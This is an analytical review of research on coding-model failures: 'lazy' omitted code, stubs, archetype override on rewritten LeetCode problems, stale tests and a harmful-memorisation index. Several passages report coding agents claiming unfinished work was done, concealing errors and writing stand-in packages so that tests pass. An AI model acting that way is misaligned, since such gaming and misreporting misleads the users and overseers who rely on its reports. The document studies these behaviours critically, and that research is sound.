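Matsakis's *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (2023) reported on 1 December that users of OpenAI's most advanced models were getting refusals or instructions for doing the task themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes growing complaints about incomplete answers, especially when users asked for code.

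OpenAI replied on 8 December through its X account ChatGPT (2023). It acknowledged feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and said it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable quotes, it added that only some prompts might be affected and that such patterns could take a long time to notice. Neither post gives a rate or a cause.

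*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark from Aider, an open-source tool that lets chat models edit a programmer's files. The benchmark has 89 tasks from nine Python projects. In each task, the model must move a method out of a large class and make it a separate function. The test checks that the new function is about as large as the old method, which catches answers that replace the code with a comment such as "...include original method body...". It doesn't run the function, so it measures only whether the code is all there.

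Aider tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo with two edit formats. In the older one, the model wrote blocks of text to find and replace. In the newer one, it wrote a unified diff, a standard format that marks added and deleted lines with plus and minus signs.

| Edit format | Score | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|
| Search and replace | 20% | 12 of 89 |
| Unified diff | 61% | 4 of 89 |

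The "3X" in the title refers to the fall from 12 tasks to four, a small sample. The score rose by the equivalent of about 36 tasks, so lazy comments can explain only a minority of the improvement. Much of the rest may have come from Aider applying edits more successfully. Aider suggests that models write more rigorously in a format that a program will read, and leave informal instructions when they seem to be talking to a person. The results fit this explanation but don't separate it from the effect of the model's familiarity with diffs. Emotional appeals, which told the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000, lowered the score in both formats.

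These omissions differ from the placeholders in HumanEval. The missing code was already in the file, so the model only had to copy it, and a human reader could follow the comment and paste it in. Length also seems to matter. On Aider's older benchmark of 133 mostly short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo typically left out code on only two or three, the ones with the most code. The complaints about ChatGPT are therefore compatible with Zhang, Yu and Zhang's finding of no deferral in short chat answers. They also checked only the first line of each body, so they would have missed code that a model left out further down.

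On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a GPT-4 Turbo version intended to reduce "laziness", which it defined as cases where the model doesn't complete a task. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, 2024). Aider's benchmark did not show a clear improvement. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new version scored higher than the November one with search and replace but lower with unified diffs, the format that worked better for both versions. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found the April version more prone to lazy coding than the earlier previews. All these models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current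 assistants.

### Unfinished code from agents

Coding agents can run tests and return to unfinished functions, so they can replace a stub left in an early draft. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often agents leave stubs in ordinary software projects. The closest count is still Adikari and Herath's, which comes from hard mathematical puzzles.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used a design that could provide a better estimate of how often models leave stubs unfilled. They removed function bodies from real projects and asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to restore them. A language model then compared each agent's code with the original, using ten labels that included one for unfilled stubs. But the study was about how well agents could build on working code, so it kept only cases where the restored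 code passed the project's existing tests. Most functions with empty bodies would have failed those tests and been excluded. Counting the unfilled-stub label before this filtering would give the rate.

Agents also sometimes report unfinished work as done. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real sessions for overselling, which includes declaring incomplete tasks finished, overstating certainty and concealing errors. A language model found severe cases, meaning those that were flagrant or had serious consequences, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. These figures include false claims about tests and don't show how many sessions involved a stub.

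Developers' comments show that some unfinished AI-written code reaches projects. *TODO* (2026) collected 81 comments in which developers mentioned generative AI and admitted a fault in the code. Of these, 17 were about requirements the code did not yet meet, and another 17 were about missing or inadequate tests. Because the study started from comments like these, it can't show what share of AI-written code is unfinished.

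A search for placeholders would miss many incomplete programs. In *RealBench*, GPT-4o generated 92.2% of the required classes in the largest projects when it wrote each project in one go, but the test pass rate was only 13.5%. *RealBench* prompted its models directly and did not run them as agents. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, also found programs that looked complete but didn't work, and agents that claimed to have finished when their own records showed they hadn't. When a required package was unavailable, the agents in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) usually wrote a stand-in that let the tests pass, though that study used one model and only 16 runs per condition.

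## LeetCode problems with a changed story or a reversed goal

A program can also be complete and run without errors but solve the wrong problem. Researchers test for this by rewriting well-known problems in two ways. Some rewrites change the story, which alters most of the wording but not the correct program. Others reverse the goal, such as asking for the smallest sum instead of the largest, which alters only a word or two but requires a different program. A model that relies on familiar wording could fail to recognize the problem in the first case and solve the original problem instead of the new one in the second.

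*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of change on nine models, the newest from early 2025. It used 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each problem in seven ways, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well the rewrites preserved the original task. A score of 10 meant the changes were purely cosmetic.

| Rewrite | What it does | Average preservation score |
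|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Wraps the task in a story | 8.89 |
| Gamification | Turns the task into a challenge for players or robots | 8.01 |
| Domain shift | Replaces the terms, so that integers become salaries, for example | 7.07 |
| Example perturbation | Makes the worked examples confusing but still valid | 6.71 |
| Distracting constraints | Adds irrelevant conditions | 3.82 |
| Soft negation | Makes a slight reversal, such as "non-decreasing" for "increasing" | 2.56 |
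| Hard negation | Reverses the goal | 1.83 |

The first five types should leave the correct program unchanged, but the low score for distracting constraints suggests that many of those constraints changed it. One example in the paper is a condition that the input is a palindrome. A program that relied on this condition would follow the prompt but fail any test whose input wasn't a palindrome.

Llama was a weak choice of rewriter, since it solved only 19 of the 100 original problems. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) asked the same model for story versions of programming problems, and only 36.7% of its stories had the required parts and a usable length. The *StoryCoder* instructions were more elaborate, so the figure doesn't apply directly here. But Roh and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, and their only judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the models they tested.

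### Two programs that lost a detail

The problem `countSeniors` is the clearest example of a model failing after its story is changed. Each passenger's record is a string of 15 characters: a ten-digit phone number, a letter for gender, a two-digit age and a two-digit seat number. The task is to count the passengers over 60.

Python counts characters from zero, so the age is in characters 11 and 12, which Python writes as `[11:13]`. Given the original problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a solution class that read `[11:13]` and passed. Given a game-style rewrite, it wrote nearly the same solution class but read `[12:14]`, which combines the last digit of the age with the first digit of the seat number. On one three-passenger input, the two versions work out as follows:

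| Record | Age from `[11:13]` | Age from `[12:14]` |
|---|---|---|
| `7868190130M7522` | 75 | 52 |
| `5303914400F9211` | 92 | 21 |
| `9273338290F4010` | 40 | 1 |
| Passengers over 60 | 2 | 0 |

Claude's second program kept the class, the loop, the counter and the age limit, and its only mistake was in a detail specific to this problem. Roh and colleagues noticed that the first program had comments, including one about where the age was stored, while the second had none. They suggest that writing comments helps a model keep its reasoning on track. One pair of programs can't establish that, and the paper doesn't print the rewritten statement, so Llama may have caused the mistake by garbling the description of the record.

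The second example, `minIncrementOperations`, comes from a domain shift. In the original problem, the program receives a list of numbers and a threshold. It can add 1 to any number repeatedly, and must find the fewest additions needed so that every three consecutive numbers include at least one at or above the threshold. In the rewrite, the numbers became the priorities of project tasks, and a schedule was "stable" if it met this condition.

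With priorities `[2, 3, 0, 0, 2]` and a threshold of 4, raising the five tasks to the threshold would cost 2, 1, 4, 4 and 2. Only two of them need raising. The second task covers the first two groups and the last task covers the third, for a total of 3. A general solution has to keep track of the groups. If *c*(*i*) is the cost of raising task *i*, the cheapest way to raise it and keep every group up to that point stable costs

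*f*(*i*) = *c*(*i*) + min(*f*(*i* − 1), *f*(*i* − 2), *f*(*i* − 3)),

with *f*(*i*) = *c*(*i*) for the first three tasks. Here *f* takes the values 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3. One of the last three tasks must reach the threshold, so the answer is the smallest of the last three values, which is 3.

Claude correctly restated the rule about three consecutive tasks, but its code raised every task to the threshold separately and returned 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 13. It had evidently read the condition, so the error arose in turning the rule into code. The code follows a very common pattern, a loop that checks each element against a limit, but one answer isn't enough to tell whether Claude fell back on that pattern or failed to work out the harder method.

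### The reported gains from storytelling

Examples like these don't show how often a new story makes a model fail. In the paper's summary table, eight of the nine models did better with stories. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 59.0% to 79.7%, and Llama from 19.0% to 44.7%.

The paper's own results by difficulty contradict this. The scores on the original problems fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems exactly. With those weights, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on the story versions is

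0.848 × 33 + 0.540 × 50 + 0.353 × 17 ≈ 28 + 27 + 6 = 61 problems out of 100.

The same calculation for every model gives the last three columns of this table. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original problems | Story, summary table | Story, recalculated | Game, recalculated | Distracting constraints, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 97.4 | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 63.4 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
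| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 91.2 | 81 | 69 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 90.4 | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 83.0 | 67 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 79.7 | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 70.5 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 57.7 | 34 | 40 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 44.7 | 22 | 28 | 17 |

On the recalculated figures, stories lowered the scores of seven models and raised those of two, by two or three problems each. The paper also reports that stories raised Llama's score on hard problems by 23.5 points, but that is only four of 17 problems, and Llama lost four medium ones.

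A different mix of problems can't explain the discrepancy, because an average can't be higher than all of its parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score on stories, 63.4%, is higher than its score on easy, medium or hard problems. On soft negation, DeepSeek-14B scores 0% at every level of difficulty but 1.1% overall. The overall figures for rewritten problems may count individual tests passed rather than problems solved, in which case the summary table compares two different measures. Roh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

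With confusing examples, the recalculated scores still rise for three models: from 19% to 31% for Llama, from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 83% to 89% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They fall for the other six. The same check doesn't work for the domain-shift results, because three of the scores for easy problems just repeat the model's overall figure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall also holds up, and is steeper than it appears in the summary table. The rewrites can't be the whole cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 94 of the same story versions. But Claude's results are so different from those of the other strong models that they need replicating. In *TREAT* (2025), which altered code rather than the wording of problems, the same Claude model lost only 6.7% on average, while GPT-4o lost more than 20%. A fault in how Roh and colleagues prompted Claude or extracted its answers could also have caused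 this fall.

### Archetype override and stale tests

Roh and colleagues use the term "archetype override" for cases where a model solves the well-known problem even though the prompt has changed its goal. In their example, `maximumOr`, the original problem gives some numbers, allows a fixed number of doublings, and asks for the largest possible bitwise OR, which compares numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever any of them has a 1. With the numbers 12 and 9 and one doubling, doubling the 9 gives the largest result, 12 OR 18, which is 30. The reversed version asks for the smallest result, which is 25, from doubling the 12 (24 OR 9). Gemini 2.5 Flash still maximised and returned 30.

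The harness marked this answer correct, because the test still expected 30. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that this was a widespread problem. Many tests were stale, meaning that they still had the original problem's answers after the goal had changed. A stale test rewards a model for ignoring the prompt and penalises one that follows it:

| Problem | Original answer | Reversed answer | Model's answer | Recorded result |
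|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sumOfSquares`, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 21 | 9 | Llama: 9 | fail |
| `sumOfSquares`, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 21 | 9 | DeepSeek-14B: 21 | pass |
| `countSeniors`, the three records above | 2 | 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1 | fail |
| `countSeniors`, the three records above | 2 | 1 | Qwen2.5-Coder: 2 | pass |
| `maximumOr`, 12 and 9 | 30 | 25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 30 | pass |

The answer key was inconsistent across models. For `countBeautifulPairs`, which counts pairs of numbers with a certain property, the correct answer on the printed input is 7 for the original goal and 3 for the reversed one. The recorded expected answer was 3 for Llama but 0 for Claude, DeepSeek-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini's correct answer of 3 was marked as a failure.

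This makes the accuracies for reversed goals impossible to interpret. Suppose that a share *s* of the tests are stale, that a share *o* of the answers solve the original problem, and that a share *r* solve the reversed one. If stale tests are equally common for both kinds of answer, then

pass rate = *s* × *o* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

The paper reports only the pass rate, so a low score could mean that a model failed the reversed problems, or that it solved them but was graded with stale tests that still expected the original answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed four of the 100 hard negations, by the same weighting as before. If most of the tests were stale, Claude can't have submitted the original solutions very often, because those would have passed.

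The same problem affects the paper's description of DeepSeek-14B, which Roh and colleagues say consistently ignored soft negations. On stale tests, ignoring them should have kept its score close to the original 88%, but it scored 0% at every level of difficulty. The individual cases show that archetype override happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 make up to ten successive one-word changes, such as "max" to "min", to each of 50 LeetCode problems. They deliberately ran models' answers to the changed problems on the original tests, so a pass suggested that the model had solved the original problem instead. The median pass rate was 46% for three mid-2025 models without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and 34% when a neutral word replaced the function's descriptive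 name. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were no better at noticing the change.

The 46% figure is better evidence than anything in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, but it probably overstates the rate of archetype override. Some one-word changes don't affect the answers to the original tests, and a later change can undo an earlier one. Ismailov and Asanova also didn't write tests for the changed problems, so an answer that failed the old tests may have been wrong for the new problem too.

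*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar tendency in reasoning problems. A language model replaced a rule in each problem with a counterfactual one and wrote a new solution. Fine-tuned models often used the standard rule instead of the new one. The examples are qualitative, and the new solutions are only as reliable as the model that wrote them.

### Story rewrites on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Roh and colleagues' experiment on newer models. The closest work on stories is *StoryCoder*, which uses them to improve results. A model chooses a type of algorithm and a genre, then retells the problem as a story with the constraints and examples worked in. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, Jang and colleagues compared five answers to one ordinary prompt with five answers to prompts that added a different story each time. They counted a problem as solved if any of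 the five passed:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With stories added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% | 66.9% |

The gains were one, four and three problems, and the prompt still included the original statement. In the main experiments, which used older models, stories gave no advantage when each problem had only about one to four attempts, so some of the method's benefit may come from five varied prompts producing more varied answers than one repeated prompt. These results don't support large gains in pass@1, but they also show no sign that a story confuses recent models when the original wording is also in the prompt.

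Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, using 12 pairs of textbook problems. In each pair, one problem has a known fast solution, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large inputs. For example, it is easy to check whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match, but the same question for three colours is NP-complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem over up to ten rounds, removing textbook wording and adding new scenarios, and stopped early if four other models failed.

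Across 12 models, accuracy on problems with fast solutions fell from 86.0% in the textbook wording to 56.4% in the last rewrite, and accuracy on NP-complete problems fell from 61.4% to 41.9%. These are worst-case figures, because the procedure kept searching for wording that made models fail. The rewrites are also long, averaging 378 words. The averages include models as small as 4 billion parameters, and the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still solved 94.4% of the rewritten problems that have fast solutions. Familiar wording evidently helps many models, but a strong model can solve most of these problems without it.

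### Sentence patterns that trigger an answer

Research on ordinary questions suggests that a model could overlook a reversed goal by responding to a familiar sentence pattern instead of the meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech. In its main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same pattern.

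To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts such as the country a city belongs to. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the words, the pattern or both. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Wording | Pattern from the same subject area | Pattern from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
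| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When antonyms reversed the sentence's meaning, the model still produced the original answer just as often as it did with synonyms. Using another subject's pattern hurt performance much more, even when the sentence still made sense. Random words usually stopped the model from giving the trained answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

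Shaib and colleagues also report the effect in existing models, including GPT-4o, but that evidence is weaker. They sorted patterns by whether the model had already answered correctly with them, so some drop on the other patterns was almost inevitable. They didn't test reasoning models or code. Still, LeetCode statements follow a rigid format, and reversing the goal changes almost none of it. If models link that format to a particular solution, as OLMo-2 linked sentence patterns to subjects, we would expect archetype override.

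### What a sound reversed-goal test needs

The most important requirement is a new reference solution for the reversed problem. Researchers can run the old and new solutions on the same inputs and keep those where the answers differ. Each model's program then faces both sets of expected answers:

| Reversed answers | Original answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | The model followed the new goal |
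| fail | pass | Archetype override |
| fail | fail | Some other error |

No program can pass both sets, because the researchers removed the inputs that would allow it. The third row would include partial changes, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to a reversed version of `matrixSum`. The original problem is to remove the largest number from each row of the matrix and add the largest of those to a score. The reversed version is to remove the smallest number from each row and subtract the smallest of those from the score. Gemini's program subtracted the smallest of the removed numbers, but it still removed the largest number from each row.

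The reversed problem also has to be sensible. Roh and colleagues reversed a problem that asks for the fewest characters left over after cutting dictionary words out of a string. The answer to the reversed problem is just the length of the string, because a program can choose to cut nothing. Reversal can also make a problem much harder. Finding the shortest route through a network is a standard exercise, but finding the longest route that never repeats a stop is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. A model may understand the new goal and still fail such a problem. Giving the reversed task in completely new wording would help show whether the model can solve it at all.

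People should check the rewritten statements as well. Sayeedi and colleagues ran their reference solutions on every example in each rewrite and required a separate model to solve it. Three student programmers then checked a sample of 480 rewrites and found that 4.2% still changed the task or introduced an error.

Researchers need to run the unchanged prompts more than once. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) selected 750 LeetCode problems that GPT-4o had solved with its first answer, then replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. But GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer twice, so a second run with the original wording might also have scored below 100%.

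## Rewritten benchmark tasks: measuring failure to adapt

One way to test whether a model adapts to a changed task is to alter the reference solution first and then write a prompt to match. In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for MBPP+. They have since revised the study as *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, adding BigCodeBench and the harmful memorisation index (HMI). The index combines how far a model's accuracy falls on changed tasks with how closely its code resembles the solutions to the original ones.

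### Making a rewritten task

In the revised study, GPT-5 changed one element of each reference solution's logic, such as a limit or a sorting order. The change had to alter the program's behaviour, so renaming a variable did not count. GPT-5 then edited the prompt to describe the new behaviour. For MBPP+, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran each new solution on the original test inputs to get the expected outputs. They built new tests for BigCodeBench.

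One MBPP+ task asks for a number in binary. The rewritten version asks for the same digits in reverse order:

```python
# Original: 8 becomes '1000'
def decimal_to_binary(n):
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

# Rewritten: 8 becomes '0001'
def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct passed the original task and failed the rewritten one. The paper's appendix gives both reference solutions but not the model's answer, so it's unclear whether the model returned `1000` again or made some other mistake. The function still takes a number and returns a string, but its name now ends in `_rev`, a hint that should, if anything, make the new task easier.

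Human annotators checked every pair of tasks. When a majority rejected a rewrite or couldn't agree, it went back to GPT-5 for another attempt. The ratings are averages, evidently out of 5:

| | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tasks | 378 | 1,140 |
| Match between new prompt and new solution | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Similarity in difficulty | 4.89 | 4.73 |
| Easier / similar / harder than the original | 5% / 91% / 4% | 10% / 79% / 11% |
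| Accepted at the first attempt | 97.6% | 94.9% |

The first rating matters most because the expected outputs on MBPP+ come from the new solution, so they match it even if it does something the prompt doesn't ask for. Only a reader comparing the prompt with the solution would notice the mismatch. The difficulty ratings also make it unlikely that the rewritten tasks are harder overall.

### The harmful memorisation index

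The index for a set of tasks is

HMI = Sim × max(0, 1 − Acc_rewritten / Acc_original).

Sim is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between a model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the original reference solutions. The other factor is the relative accuracy drop, the share of its original accuracy that the model loses on the rewritten tasks. If the average similarity is 0.6 and accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, the model has lost 15% of its original accuracy, and the index is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If the model does at least as well on the rewritten tasks as on the originals, the index is zero, however similar its answers are to the reference solutions.

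Relative drops are unreliable when a model solves very few tasks. For example, a fall from 4% to 2% would count as a 50% drop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore compare only models that solve at least 50 of the original tasks and at least 10% of them.

A more basic problem is that the two factors can come from different tasks. In an invented example, two models each solve eight of ten original tasks. After the tasks are rewritten, each model fails two of those eight and the two it had failed originally.

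| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy drop | 25% | 25% |
| Similarity of the two new failures | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Similarity of the other eight answers | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average similarity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HMI | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The index does not distinguish between Model X and Model Y, although they failed in different ways. Model X copied the old solution both times it newly failed. Model Y wrote something quite different when it newly failed, and its average similarity is high only because its other answers resemble the original solutions.

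The paper's per-task version, iHMI, uses the same evidence for each task separately: whether the model solved the original, whether it failed the rewrite, and how closely the failing code resembles the original solution. This is much closer to the definition of harmful memorisation, which describes what happens on a single task. iHMI would give Model X a far higher score than Model Y. It would also detect individual failures in a model whose overall accuracy didn't fall.

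### Results by model size and type of edit

The clearest results come from Qwen-2.5 Instruct, a family of open general-purpose models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also had the prompts reworded without changing the task, to check whether new wording alone would lower accuracy. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each version:

| Size | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ reworded | MBPP+ rewritten | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench reworded | BigCodeBench rewritten |
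|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.2 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.5B | 57.7 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
| 3B | 62.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 68.5 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 19.6 |
| 14B | 70.4 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 24.6 |
| 32B | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 27.0 |

On MBPP+, the gap between original and rewritten tasks closes as the models grow. The index falls from 0.072 for the smallest model to 0.011 at 14 billion parameters and zero at 32 billion. The Coder models, a related family with more training on code, improve less. Their index falls from 0.062 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.031 at 14 billion, then rises slightly to 0.035 at 32 billion. More exposure to public code could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this by comparing models that differ only in how much public code they were trained on.

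The results differ on BigCodeBench, where the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model loses 39% of its original accuracy. The index at 14 billion parameters is 0.084 for Instruct and 0.124 for Coder. Rewording accounts for little of the lost accuracy. Among the five models above the accuracy threshold, it reduced accuracy by an average of 5% of the original, compared with 46% for the changed tasks.

However, the rewording control doesn't account for changes to the tests. The reworded tasks kept their original tests, while the rewritten BigCodeBench tasks have new ones. If some of the new tests check details that the prompt doesn't state, accuracy would fall for reasons unrelated to memorisation. MBPP+ is less likely to have this problem because its test inputs stayed the same.

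The type of edit also matters. The next table gives the relative accuracy drop for Instruct models on the four types with enough examples in both benchmarks:

| Edit | Example | MBPP+, 0.5B | MBPP+, 14B | BigCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed constraint | a new limit or step size | 38.2% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Changed data | taking logarithms before the main calculation | 34.5% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
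| Reversed logic | `max` becomes `min` | 33.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Swapped component | `sum` becomes `max` | 8.7% | 5.1% | 30.0% |

Reversing the logic is the same kind of change as the reversed goals in LeetCode problems. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 80.9% of the reversed tasks and 72.1% of the originals. This is evidence against a strong pull towards the original solution, because a reversal usually leaves most of the prompt intact. The larger losses on changed constraints may instead come from the difficulty of tracking an extra condition.

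Some of the study's most striking percentages rest on very few tasks. The smallest Instruct model's accuracy falls 75% on reversed BigCodeBench tasks, but it solved only four of the 50 originals and one of the rewrites. Its overall accuracy on that benchmark is also below the paper's threshold, so the paper excludes it from one table but reports an index of 0.174 for it in another.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

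Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference solutions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, lets the model write its own programs. In this study it gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed every test and 0 to any other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied each method separately to the same Llama-3.1-8B model:

| Model | Similarity to original solutions | Relative accuracy drop | HMI |
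|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 37.3% | 0.072 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.409 | 44.4% | 0.182 |
| After PPO | 0.222 | 36.0% | 0.080 |

Fine-tuning and PPO both raised accuracy on the original tasks, and fine-tuning raised it more. Fine-tuning also more than doubled the index, while PPO barely changed it. The pattern was the same for the Qwen models.

Most of the increase in the index after fine-tuning comes from similarity. Had similarity stayed at 0.192, the larger accuracy drop would have raised the index only to 0.085. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write in the style of the reference solutions, so even a correct answer to a rewritten task would be expected to resemble the original solution more closely. PPO doesn't reward style, so a model can pass with any program that works.

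The methods also used different rules for choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Fine-tuning used the last checkpoint before overfitting, when further training makes a model worse on new tasks, while PPO used the one with the highest reward on validation tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general advantage for PPO.

### Does the similarity score add anything?

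A correct answer to a rewritten task is often nearly identical to the original solution. In one BigCodeBench rewrite, the task is to find the *k* smallest numbers in a list instead of the *k* largest, and the reference solution replaces `heapq.nlargest` with `heapq.nsmallest`. Similarity to the original solution would be close to 1 whether a model follows the new prompt or copies the old program.

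The published figures suggest that similarity explains little of the difference in the index between ordinary models. Dividing the index by the relative accuracy drop gives the average similarity, which on MBPP+ is 0.268 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Instruct model and 0.273 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The index falls from 0.072 to 0.011 between these models entirely because the relative accuracy drop is smaller. On BigCodeBench, the 14-billion-parameter model has a lower similarity than on MBPP+, 0.228, but its index is seven times as high.

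The index guards against treating similar code as harmful in itself, because it multiplies similarity by the drop in accuracy. But the first version of the study used a better safeguard, which the revised index leaves out. It compared each answer's syntax tree (a diagram of the program's structure) with those of both the original solution and the new one. An answer closer to the original solution than to the new one is better evidence of reuse than similarity to the original alone.

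In the first version, Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 MBPP+ tasks, then tested it on those tasks and on rewrites of them. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks, and both similarity scores are for answers to the rewritten versions:

| Training | Original tasks solved | Rewritten tasks solved | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
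| None | 61.5% | 44.2% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| 10 epochs | 65.4% | 36.7% | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| 20 epochs | 82.3% | 42.9% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| 60 epochs | 94.2% | 42.9% | 0.612 | 0.279 |

Before training, the model's answers were closer to the new solutions than to the old ones. The same was true of the other three models, so these averages are no evidence that models fell back on the old programs. But the averages include correct answers, which could hide copying among the failures. After 20 epochs of training, the model's answers were much closer to the old solutions. The cause is known because the researchers had put those solutions in the training data. A general change in style can't explain the shift, because similarity to the new solutions hardly changed.

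The table also shows a weakness of relative accuracy drops, which can grow even when a model barely gets worse at the rewritten tasks. The model solved 100 rewritten tasks before training and 97 after 20 epochs. The gap grew mainly because the model had become better at the originals. On these figures, the later index rises from 0.044 to 0.239.

After 20 epochs of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the rewritten tasks had fallen from 42.0% to 19.0%. Its accuracy had also fallen from 35.1% to 14.0% on 57 validation tasks that were not in its training data, so general damage from the training could explain most of its losses on the rewritten tasks.

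The study's own case study shows why the failing code needs closer inspection. The original task is to find the area of a rectangle from its two sides. The rewrite gives the perimeter and one side. For a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, the other side is (14 − 2 × 3) / 2 = 4, so the area is 12. Three answers are possible:

| Method | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the remaining length, then multiply | 12 | Correct |
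| Forget to halve it | 24 | Algebra mistake |
| Multiply the two inputs | 42 | Old solution applied to new inputs |

The untrained model and the model fine-tuned on the original tasks both failed to halve the length. Their program accounts for the changed inputs but gets the algebra wrong, so it is not the old solution, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the error as memorisation. The models fine-tuned on rewritten tasks, or on a mixture of both kinds, multiplied the perimeter by the side, which does reproduce the old solution.

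Lack of knowledge can also look like a failure to adapt. In another example from the appendix, the original task asks for the *n*th decagonal number, 4*n*² − 3*n*, and the rewrite asks for the *n*th dodecagonal number, 5*n*² − 4*n*. GPT-5 judged the two equally difficult because both follow from the same general formula. A model that had often seen the first formula but rarely the second might still fail only the rewrite, without confusing the two tasks.

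Running each failing program on the original task's tests would separate many of these cases, but neither version of the index does this. The revised paper acknowledges that its controls don't rule out a more general failure to adapt to changed requirements, so HMI is best read as a measure of lost accuracy, with some supporting evidence from similarity.

### Asking the same question with different numbers

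Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson made smaller changes in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. Their benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 questions with blanks for numbers or short strings. One asks for a function that adds up the even integers between two positions in a list, such as positions 1 and 8. Filling a question's blanks in different ways gives a question neighbourhood, a set of questions that differ only in those values.

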